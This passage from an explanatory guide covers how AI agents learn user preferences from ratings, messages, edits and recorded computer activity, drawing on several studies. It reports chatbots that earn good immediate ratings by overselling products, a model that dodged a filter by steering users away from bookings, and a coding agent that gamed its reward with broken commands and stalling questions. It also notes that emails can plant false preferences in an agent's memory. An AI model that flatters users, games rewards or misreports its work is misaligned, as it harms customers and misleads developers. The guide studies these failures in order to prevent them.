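If immediate ratings reward false optimism, the developer can wait to collect them until the user knows what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues did this in simulation. After a simulated customer decided whether to buy, a language model forecast the likely outcome, such as the new television turning out not to have 8K resolution. The evaluator chose between two conversations only after seeing this forecast. Even if the forecast is sometimes wrong, it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making false promises.

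They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who each had to find a product that met a given requirement. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated again. The last column shows the benefit to the customer, which is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

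| Training ratings collected | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% | −0.16 |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% | 0.43 |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one led most of its customers to a purchase they regretted. A company that compared them only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have had no reason to prefer the other.

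Hindsight was unusually easy in the experiment because participants learned immediately and with certainty whether the product was right, and because the researchers set the requirement instead of leaving it to participants' own tastes. Real users may never find out whether a product was right. Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that later ratings will help with harm that users eventually notice, such as a missed connection, but much less with a false belief they never correct.

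A booking agent can ask the traveller to rate the trip after she has sat through the layover and landed, instead of simulating the outcome. The developer would get fewer ratings if people ignored late requests, and would have to separate the effect of the agent's choices from that of snow delays. The developer should also keep the rating she gave at purchase, because if the later rating is much lower, the agent may have oversold the flight.

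### Testing for flattery separately

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block a launch over such problems even when user tests looked good. A useful test has to separate flattery from deserved agreement. To do this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues first label whether the user's claim is valid, then have a language model judge the answer. The model's judgments matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

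A builder can copy their experiment by sending the agent the same factual question with the user's profile, with someone else's and with no profile. The three answers should agree on the facts. If the facts change only with the user's own profile, the agent may be adjusting them to please her. The researchers suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a task calls for factual correction, but they didn't test whether this works. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell when to use a memory and when to suppress or update it.

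Filtering the training data has mixed results. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter caught less often. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task but improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so these tests could make a harmful model look safer.

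Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness, and the rules rewarded answers that validated the user's views and penalized ones that challenged them. A small model trained on rules for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favored the opposite values. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement. When they picked values at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

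### Limiting what one user's ratings can change

The case for this remedy is mostly indirect. Capping how many ratings the developer counts from each person would stop a few heavy raters from dominating the shared model. In the essay study, counting one rating per student would cut the 71 repeat raters' share of the ratings from 68% to 27%. But a cap wouldn't have protected the vulnerable users in the therapy experiment. If 2% of a million users are vulnerable, that is 20,000 people, and their ratings can teach a model to target them even if each person rates only once.

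Applying each person's ratings only to their own agent protects other users but may leave that person worse off. Williams and colleagues warn that users could, even unintentionally, train harmful behavior that appears only with their profile, for example through a memory feature. They expect that training a separate model for each user would make the problem worse, though they tested neither arrangement.

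So a builder should also limit which behaviors a rating can change. If the traveller gives a thumbs-down after landing, the agent can ask about the layover and use her answer to change how it ranks flights. Her ratings shouldn't affect whether it tells her that a booking failed or that a connection is too short.

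## Reading feedback from messages and edits

A traveller who never rates anything still replies to the agent and edits its drafts. She does both to get her trip booked, so this feedback takes no extra effort, and it contains more detail than a thumbs-down. But because she isn't trying to teach the agent, it has to infer what each message or edit reveals about her preferences, if anything.

### From a reply to a preference

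The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Take what the user did next, which is either her following message or the difference between the agent's draft and her final version.
2. Decide whether it comments on the agent's last output.
3. If it does, classify it, for example as praise, a complaint or a correction.
4. Infer a preference that would explain it.
5. Use that preference in later work, and check whether she stops making the same change.

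The second step is harder than it looks. Suppose the agent proposes a flight on 3 March and she replies, "Find me one on 4 March." There are at least three possible causes:

- **An error.** She said earlier in the conversation that her meeting had moved, and the agent searched the old date.
- **A changed mind.** She saw the fare for 3 March and decided to leave a day later.
- **A new task.** She is happy with the flight, and a colleague needs one the next day.

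The agent should correct its search in the first case, replace the date in the second, and keep the 3 March flight while looking for another in the third. It can detect the first case by rereading the conversation. To tell the other two apart, it can ask, "Instead of the 3 March flight, or as well?" Only the second case, where she changed her mind, suggests a lasting preference, that she will move a trip to save money, and one message is weak evidence for it.

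### What chatbot users write back

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looks for feedback in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people go to compare models, so it has many short or ill-defined test questions. WildChat comes from a free service that offered OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for users' conversation logs. Its users were mostly doing everyday tasks, and their conversations are longer. A complaint in WildChat is therefore more likely than one in LMSYS-chat-1M to come from someone who needed the answer.

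The researchers sorted feedback into five types: praising the answer, rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and explaining how to fix it, and asking for information the answer left out. They call all five implicit, although a user who explains how to fix an answer is giving explicit feedback in the usual sense.

Praise was a poor guide because some users praised the model for writing something it should have refused to write. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers therefore concentrated on negative feedback.

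People labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and GPT-4o-mini then labeled the same messages. When sorting them into praise, complaints and neither, it matched the human labels 55% of the time. Only 30% of the messages it marked as complaints had been labeled as complaints by people.

The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 requests, and the small models were trained to imitate them. In one version, GPT-4o-mini received only the original request, while in another it also received the old answer and the user's complaint. The researchers also tried training directly on the old answers, making praised answers more likely and criticized ones less likely.

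They scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions written for the test, and on 500 WildBench questions from real users. The table shows the results for WildChat data.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Old answers, praised and criticized | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
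| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

The baseline uses new answers to random requests to measure how much a small model gains just from imitating a stronger one. Compared with this baseline, using the complaints raised both models' MT-Bench scores but lowered their WildBench scores. With LMSYS data, using the complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores and raised only Vicuna's MT-Bench score.

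WildBench questions are about five times as long as MT-Bench questions and usually spell out what the user wants. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. A booking agent trained this way might learn that people who ask for the cheapest flight often complain about layovers, and then ignore a traveller who really wants the cheapest. The weak detector is another possible cause. If most of the supposed complaints were something else, such as a new question, GPT-4o-mini was often revising an answer to fix a fault that no user had pointed out.

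### WildReward

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead used WildChat to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. Developers can then use those scores as the reward when training another model.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, first classified 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In a manual check of 200 cases, most of the messages without feedback were unrelated new requests. Some of the negative messages were complaints about a model correctly refusing a request.

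The researchers then filtered the data:

1. The same language model sorted each follow-up into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, engagement and satisfaction. It chose neutral unless the evidence was strong.
2. A program changed a neutral case to positive if the user had given positive feedback on a similar topic within two turns. This added about 12,310 positive cases. The researchers checked 20 and found that 90% supported the assumption.
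3. The language model looked for complaints about justified refusals, and the researchers corrected 572 of them.
4. They discarded the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000.

The reward model learned to predict the four remaining levels, numbered from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction). Its score is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that the answer belongs above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6.

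The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the model did about as well as reward models trained on paid annotators' choices between answers. It came first in two of seven comparisons. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model rates correct answers above well-presented wrong ones, it scored 69.7%, and the best other model scored 62.8%. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, and the best model scored 95.1%.

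The 572 corrections were only 0.3% of the data, but without them the smaller version preferred a refusal in only 28.5% of cases where refusing was right, down from 90.4%. The corrections also weakened the model's preference for helpful answers to harmless requests, from 97% of the time without them to 72% with them. A small group of unjustified complaints can thus change a model's behavior a great deal, and correcting them can make it too cautious.

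Finally, the researchers used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B. Llama wrote eight answers to each request, and training made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely and answers like the lowest-scoring one less likely. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. When the researchers collected all of Llama's answers before training, instead of collecting new ones as the model changed, the average reached only 58.6.

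### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

The papers disagree on how often WildChat users give feedback. Liu and colleagues count it in 165 of 179 follow-ups (92%), and Peng and colleagues in 18%. Part of the difference comes from the sample, because Liu and colleagues labeled only 34 WildChat conversations, and nearly half of the follow-ups came late in long conversations. Their count is also hard to reconcile with their detector's scores. The detector was right 55% of the time at telling praise, complaints and other messages apart, but only 42% of the time at spotting feedback of either kind. Both scores can't come from a single set of labels, because merging praise and complaints into one category can only remove mistakes.

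The definitions differ too. Liu and colleagues count a request for something the answer left out as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as engagement, which is mildly positive. If the traveller asks, "How long is the layover?", her question could count as negative under the first definition and positive under the second, though she may only want the information.

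The most important difference is probably how each method uses a complaint. Liu and colleagues use it to rewrite one answer, so a misread message produces a bad training example. Peng and colleagues combine 186,000 judgments into a general scorer, where random mistakes partly cancel out, and apply that scorer to fresh answers. Their evaluation is also less demanding, because it compares their result with the untrained model and with another reward model, whereas Liu and colleagues test whether complaints add anything to imitating a stronger model.

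Both verdicts can be right, because many complaints together can show what makes an answer good even though a single complaint is an unreliable guide to improving a single answer. This is a problem for personalization, because an agent that serves one traveller has only her few messages to learn from.

### PRELUDE: learning from edits

An edit is easier to interpret than a message in one respect, because it shows what the user wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, set up a test called PRELUDE, in which an agent writes summaries and emails for a user who edits them. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

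1. The agent finds past documents similar to the new one and combines the preferences it inferred from them.
2. It writes a draft that follows those preferences.
3. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
4. If the edits exceed a set threshold, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain them, such as "bullet points, brief". Otherwise, the agent keeps the preference it used.
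5. The agent stores the preference with the document's topic for later use.

The measure of editing effort is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. For example, changing "please book the cheap flight" to "book the direct flight" takes one deletion and one substitution, so the distance is 2. (The researchers count tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

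GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the kind of document, and the agent had to infer those preferences. The table shows the total edit distance over 200 documents, using the best version of CIPHER for each task.

| Agent | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Learns one preference for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
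| Knows the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. The agent that learned a single preference for all summaries did worse than the agent that learned nothing, because this user wanted news articles rewritten as playful stories and encyclopedia pages as bullet points. Similarly, an agent that applies the traveller's work-trip preferences to her holidays may do worse than one that has learned nothing about her.

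The simulated user edits every draft that it judges not to match its preference. A real user might send a good enough email without editing it, and CIPHER would then store a wrong guess about her preference as if she had confirmed it. Gao and colleagues had three people edit 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from the agent that knew the true preference. CIPHER's summaries needed about twice as much editing (an average edit distance of 211, compared with 98). But the researchers had told these people which preference to apply, so the edits didn't reflect their own tastes.

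### PREDICT: testing the inference

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) found that edit distance is a poor measure of whether an agent has understood the user. Across agents that knew different parts of the true preference, edit distance had a correlation below 0.5 with how well the agent's preferences matched the true ones. Two drafts written from the same preference can differ in most of their words. The draft also influences the user, who tends to keep some of its wording.

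PREDICT therefore doesn't use edits. The user and the agent each write their own version, and the agent learns from the difference in three stages:

1. It infers preferences that would explain the difference, writes a new version using them and compares again, up to three times.
2. It splits each preference into parts, so that one wrong part doesn't spoil the rest.
3. It tests each part against the user's other texts. A language model scores each text from −2 (strongly contradicts the preference) to +2 (strongly confirms it), and the agent drops any part that averages below 0.25 over at least two texts.

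In the flight example, suppose the agent infers "prefers slow daytime flights" from the ticket the traveller bought for her mother. If that note scores −1 and 0 on two of her own trips, its average is −0.5 and it disappears. But she flies only a few times a year, so the note may last for months.

PREDICT reached about 73% on writing tasks and CIPHER about 32%, on a scale where 0% is an agent with no preferences and 100% is one that knows the true preferences. (These averages are calculated from the paper's scores, and the paper reports the gap as 41 points.) The third stage added 1.6 to 7 points, depending on the task. Showing the model the user's past texts worked as well as PREDICT for emails and better for summaries, and combining the two worked best.

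GPT-4o played the user in the writing tests, and there was no trial with people. The agent can also learn from a text only if the user writes it herself. A real user might supply a few old emails, but she won't write every new one just so the agent can compare.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to train a model on user edits from a product's logs. It notes that the users in the logs may want different things from the user the agent serves later, but it tests personalization on simulated users.

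### What real editors change

Many doctors use software that drafts notes from recorded appointments, and their corrections to these drafts provide real edits in large numbers. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 appointments from one such product, covering more than 50 medical specialties. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one *ungrounded* edit, one that the model's input doesn't support. For example, a doctor may add a test result that nobody mentioned during the appointment. The edit may well be correct, but a model trained to reproduce it learns to make up test results.

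This problem can't arise with PRELUDE's simulated editors, because they make every edit to satisfy a stated preference. In the flight example, the traveller might replace the hotel in a draft itinerary with one across town because her client phoned to move the meeting. An agent that doesn't know about the call could wrongly conclude that she dislikes the first hotel.

Jeong and colleagues couldn't release the doctors' edits, so they ran their training experiments on simulated ones. They took 5,821 hospital stays from a public database, had small models draft summaries, and had GPT-5.5 revise the drafts to match what the doctors had actually written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and judged them all reasonable. Training on the raw edits brought the model's summaries closer to the doctors' but added unsupported claims. Filtering out ungrounded edits and edits of personal style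 kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the unsupported claims. Most of the researchers work or have worked for Abridge, a company that sells such software. Outsiders can't check the 45% figure because the data are private.

The researchers discard personal edits because they want a model that suits every doctor. A builder who wants to personalize an agent should keep those edits and put them in the user's profile. Before storing anything, the agent should split the changes by reason, because one round of editing can contain several kinds:

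| Change to a draft itinerary | Likely reason | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| She corrects a departure time that the booking record shows | The agent made an error | Fix the fault for all users |
| She replaces the hotel after a phone call | She knew something the agent didn't | Apply it to this trip only |
| She turns paragraphs into a list, as on her last two trips | Personal style | Add it to her profile |

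### Products that train on what users accept

Some developers now train on real users' behavior at a very large scale. The companies reported the figures below themselves, without sample sizes or margins of error.

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report over 400 million requests a day and explain the training with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

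0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems to have improved mainly by leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

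Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its agent for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The team prefers real users to simulated ones because simulated users never behave quite like real ones. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

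They also report two ways the model learned to avoid penalties. At first, the developers discarded any attempt that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands when it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. If the company hadn't noticed and changed the reward, the agent would have kept asking more and editing less. A builder who trains an agent on edits should therefore track how often it asks questions, because an increase may not mean it has become more careful.

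GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for its own coding assistant, Copilot, and 20% more characters that programmers accepted and then kept. Text that people keep is better evidence than acceptance alone, because people often accept output without checking it, as participants did with faulty plans in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. GitHub also tries its most promising new models on a small share of real requests and compares how often people accept or hide the suggestions.

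### What most users want and what one user wants

These products mainly learn what their users want on average. Jackson and colleagues say they are still exploring how to adapt Composer to particular organizations, and they don't mention individuals. WildReward also models the general user, and it improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people.

Suppose a booking service trains its agent with Cursor's simple reward, and 70% of its customers always accept an aisle seat while 30% always reject one. If the agent has no information about individual customers, suggesting the aisle to everyone earns an average of 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 per booking, while suggesting the window earns 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, so the agent learns to suggest the aisle. The 30% then have to reject the same suggestion on every trip, even though the overall acceptance rate looks good. If the agent's input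 includes each customer's past choices, the same reward trains it to suggest the right seat to each person, which earns 0.75 per booking.

The developer can look for this problem by calculating the acceptance rate for each customer as well as the average. If a customer keeps making the same change while most customers accept the default, the change belongs in that customer's profile. If most customers make it, the developer should change the default.

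## Learning from choices and recorded activity

If a customer has always picked the aisle seat, an agent can copy that choice without asking her to describe her preference. Airlines and shops already hold long records of what people chose, and a computer can record nearly everything its owner does on it. An agent that could work out what someone wants from such records would rarely need to ask.

### Choosing and describing compared

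Ellis and Huang tested whether people convey their preferences better by choosing or by describing. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. A lottery is a list of cash prizes and their chances, so a pair might offer $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45 (invented figures). The subject then wrote a prompt for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their 13 choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which the researchers used as the ground truth for their preferences.

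The subjects had good reason to take both tasks seriously, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent picked using either source. They didn't know the researchers would compare the agents' choices with the subjects' own final choices, so they had no reason to make their final choices fit what they had written. The researchers excluded six people whose prompts were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into them, which left 267 subjects. All the agents in the table ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

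| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, with a standard economic model instead of an AI agent | 75% |

Agents given a person's earlier choices did better than agents given the prompt, by a small but statistically reliable margin. Out of 13 new choices, an agent that knew nothing about the person got about 8.5 right, an agent with the prompt got 9.2, and an agent with the earlier choices got 9.6.

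Two hard choices, between lotteries of similar value, were enough to match the prompt, but two easy ones, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery, were not. The same should hold for flights. If two flights differ only in price, the agent learns nothing from the traveller's pick about how much she values her time. If she picks flight B over flight A, an hour is worth at least $31.25 to her. The agent can then show her a pair in which one flight costs $800 more but saves 16 hours, or $50 per hour saved. If she picks the cheaper flight, an hour is worth between $31.25 and $50 to her.

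Claude's prompts did about as well as the choices, so the useful information can be put into words. But Claude wrote them from the 13 choices, so the result doesn't show that the subjects could have supplied the same information from self-knowledge. Their own prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. The quality of the summary also matters. When the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it reached only 71% with prompts it had written, but 74% with Claude's. A builder could have a capable model draft a description from the traveller's past bookings and ask her to correct it, which is easier for her than writing one.

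### Who gains from choosing

Choices worked better for 46% of the subjects and prompts for 28%, and the rest did equally well with both. Which worked better was related to how well each person fit *expected utility*, the standard economic theory of choice under risk.

Many people prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under expected utility theory they should choose the same prize both times. The first 13 questions gave each subject four opportunities to show this or a related inconsistency. Each inconsistency was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the prompt agent's accuracy and 2.6 points in the choice agent's. Among the quarter of subjects who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Perhaps inconsistent choosers have more complicated preferences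 that they can act on but not explain.

People didn't know which group they were in. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, excluding ties, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, so their expectations were the problem. A builder therefore shouldn't rely on a settings page that asks the traveller whether the agent should learn from what she does or follow what she writes. The agent can instead predict her next few bookings from each source and compare the predictions with what she books.

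If an agent has both a written profile and a purchase history, the underlying model affects which one it follows. The researchers gave one agent both sources, which pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of the questions. In those cases, Claude followed the written prompt 67% of the time and GPT 49%. The traveller who asks for the cheapest flight but keeps paying for short layovers might therefore get a different ticket after the developer switches models. An explicit rule would prevent this. For example, the agent could always follow the current request and mention the conflict before it pays.

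### What lotteries leave out

A lottery has only prizes and chances, and the screen showed both, along with summary figures such as the average payment. A traveller choosing a flight may overlook some of its features, such as the airline, departure time, airport or seat. Two choices can reveal a lot when the main unknown is how much risk a person accepts, but they would leave most of the eight feature weights undetermined in the flight game of Lin and colleagues.

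The subjects also made choices only on their own behalf. Sessions averaged 27 minutes, which is too short for preferences to drift or habits to form. The new questions closely resembled the old ones, whereas a travel agent may have to use what it learned about long flights to choose hotels.

Ellis and Huang suggest studying situations where people's actions differ from what they say, for example because they give in to temptation or want to make a good impression. It is then unclear whether their words or their actions should count as the truth. In Ellis and Huang's own experiment, an agent's prediction counts as correct if it matches the later choice, even if that choice is a mistake. That is fine for measuring prediction, but the traveller may want an agent that doesn't repeat her mistakes.

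### Why behavior doesn't settle what someone wants

Suppose the traveller buys flight A ($1,400, 19-hour layover) rather than flight B ($1,900, 3-hour layover). Each of these explanations fits:

- She counts an hour of waiting as a cost of $20 and wants the lowest total. Flight A comes to $1,780 and flight B to $1,960, so she buys A.
- She wants the highest total, but always buys the flight she wants least.
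- She doesn't care about either, and buys whatever is at the top of the list.

The agent could rule out the third explanation by changing the order of the flights, but no purchase can distinguish the first two. Suppose one person values each flight *x* at *R*(*x*) and always picks the flight they value most. A second person has exactly opposite values, −*R*(*x*), and always picks the flight they value least. Both buy the same ticket from any list, because the flight with the smallest −*R*(*x*) is the one with the largest *R*(*x*). To satisfy them, however, an agent would have to buy the first person the flight with the largest *R*(*x*) and the second person the flight with the smallest.

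Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) generalized this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behavior as the result of two unknowns, what a person wants and how they act on it. They prove that any behavior fits many different combinations of the two, so more observations of the same kind don't help. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. In the flight example, the absurd explanation is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, because they differ by only two minus signs. Inferring preferences also requires an assumption about how people's actions relate to their wants, which behavior alone can't supply.

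The economic model in the lottery experiment contains such an assumption. It allows for random errors, so that the better option is only more likely to win. In the usual form of such a model, the probability of choosing B over A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(*u*(B) − *u*(A)))),

where *u* is the value of each option to the person and *β* (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If B is worth 2 units more than A and *β* is 1, the probability is 88%. If B is worth 2 units *less* and *β* is −1, the two minus signs cancel and the probability is still 88%. Economists assume that *β* is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer.

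Language models have presumably learned from human writing the sensible assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer. But that assumption cannot identify which of the traveller's purchases did not reflect their preferences.

### Habits, missing options and regret

A purchase can mislead an agent for quite ordinary reasons. The traveller may fly with one airline only because she did so the first time. She may have accepted a long layover because every shorter connection had sold out. The agent can check some of these possibilities if it keeps the right records:

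| What the history shows | What else could explain it | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| The same airline on every trip | Habit | Show her an equally cheap flight on another airline with a shorter layover |
| A 19-hour layover | Nothing better was on sale | The search results from the day of purchase |
| A slow daytime flight | She bought it for someone else | The passenger's name |
| A very cheap fare | She regretted it afterward | Ask her after the trip whether she would book it again |

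Regretted choices are the hardest case, because the behavior is real and may recur. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework even though she wants to learn the subject. A system that learns only from her behavior would offer to do more of her homework.

The same problem occurs on a large scale in social media, where platforms commonly rank posts by *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes and viewing time. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and surveyed users about the posts. The engagement-based ranking favored emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more of their own side's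 views. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect standard too, but they revealed a problem that couldn't be seen from clicks.

One action can also serve several purposes. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who compares rents in another city and messages a partner about its schools. The person may want a stable home for a growing family or may want to leave a community where they no longer feel they belong. An agent that knew the reason could make much better suggestions, but the searches may look the same in both cases. The researchers argue that more data or a better model can't always determine which reason is the right one.

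### From screenshots to statements about a person

Some researchers nevertheless try to infer preferences from everything a person does on a computer. Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that works as follows:

1. A program takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks.
2. A model that can read images writes down what is on the screen and what the user did.
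3. A language model tries to filter out anything the user wouldn't expect to share, such as bank details.
4. A language model explains what the user seems to be doing, then writes a statement about the user and rates its confidence in the statement from 1 to 10.
5. The program looks for similar statements already on file, and the language model revises them in light of the new evidence, which can raise or lower their confidence.
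6. The user can read the statements and edit, delete or add to them.

The confidence rating distinguishes information on the screen from the model's inferences. When a wedding invitation appeared, the statement that the user was invited got full confidence, but the statement that he needed to buy or rent a suit got 4 out of 10.

Revision can raise the system's confidence in a statement too much. In one of the paper's examples, the file contains the statement that a user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. After the user sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system revises the statement to say that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 10. A builder could limit how much one event can change the rating.

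Each statement also gets a score for how quickly it goes out of date. The formula and the examples contradict each other, so a builder who copies this part should be careful. The lasting fact that someone is a PhD student scores 1.0, and a passing problem with a computer program scores 0.6. The formula multiplies a statement's relevance by e^(−2 × score × age in days), so a higher score makes a statement fade faster. The lasting fact would keep only 14% of its relevance after a day.

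An assistant called Gumbo uses the statements to decide when to offer help. It makes a suggestion if the expected benefit of speaking up exceeds that of staying silent, which works out to

*P* > *F* ÷ (*B* + *M* + *F*).

*P* is the probability that the user would want the suggestion, *B* is the benefit if they do, *M* is the harm of withholding a suggestion they would have wanted, and *F* is the harm of an unwanted one. If *B* is 6, *M* is 2 and *F* is 4 (invented values), Gumbo makes the suggestion when *P* is above one third. A language model estimates all four values from statements about the user, so a wrong statement can distort both the probability and the harms. Too many suggestions still got through, so the researchers added a limit of one per minute.

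### Trials with computer users

Shaikh and colleagues first had eighteen people each run the system on their last 200 emails and judge whether its statements were true. Five other people then ran it on their screen activity for five days, and Gumbo made suggestions on the last four.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to find out why people do things. Their system looks for patterns and contradictions in one day's observations, then in the conclusions from several days. One observation can support several conclusions. Sapkota and colleagues went further and tried to infer life goals with Tempo, a system that groups clicks into actions, actions into activities and activities into goals.

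| Study | People and duration | How participants judged accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues, email | 18 people, 200 emails each | True or false | 76% true |
| Shaikh and colleagues, screen | 5 people, 5 days | True or false | 79% true |
| Zhao and colleagues | 9 people, at least 4 days | Agreement from −3 to 3 | Average 1.30 |
| Sapkota and colleagues | 14 people, 1 week | Agreement from −3 to 3 | Average 1.25, and 80% of goals at 1 or above |

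These figures need some care, partly because a true statement can be useless. One participant in the screen study responded to a list of correct facts by asking what was so special about it. Also, in the email test, simpler versions of the system that couldn't look up earlier statements were about as accurate as the full one, at 73% and 74%.

The full system's main advantage was better confidence ratings. The *Brier score* measures these as the average squared difference between the stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. On email, the full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that revised statements without looking up the relevant old ones. But giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored 0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 0.18. In the screen study, the system scored 0.28, while a constant 79% would have scored about 0.17.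 (The scores for constant confidence are calculated from the paper's averages.) The ratings were mostly too low, which is safer than too high, and every email statement with the top rating was true. An agent could therefore act on the top ratings, but it shouldn't treat a rating of 6 as a 60% chance that the statement is true.

Participants rated the statements about motives as deeper and were more likely to agree that these statements revealed something important about who they were. On the scale from −3 to 3, the statements about motives averaged 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for statements from Shaikh and colleagues' system. Participants also rated the statements about motives as less accurate, at 1.30 compared with 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth doesn't compromise accuracy, because the difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). But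 with nine participants, a real loss of accuracy could easily fail to reach significance.

A second trial with 12 people tested whether the deeper statements led to better help. Participants rated actions that an agent proposed for tasks such as writing a research paper. On a scale from 1 to 7 for addressing participants' underlying needs, actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 and actions based on the task's immediate context scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. People liked the proposals, but the ratings don't show whether the proposals changed anything.

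### The errors

Some errors came from evidence that wasn't about the user. One participant in the email study had received a *phishing* message, a fraudulent email meant to trick the recipient, and the system recorded its subject as the participant's interest with fairly high confidence. Similarly, an agent with access to the traveller's inbox might conclude from an airline's advertising that she loves cruises, and anyone who can email her could try to make the agent record a false preference.

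Other errors came from a short or one-sided record. One participant's week fell during spring break, and she didn't recognize her usual self in the conclusions. Tempo's record covered much more work than family life because its participants used their laptops mostly for work. Tempo also merged unrelated activities that happened at about the same time.

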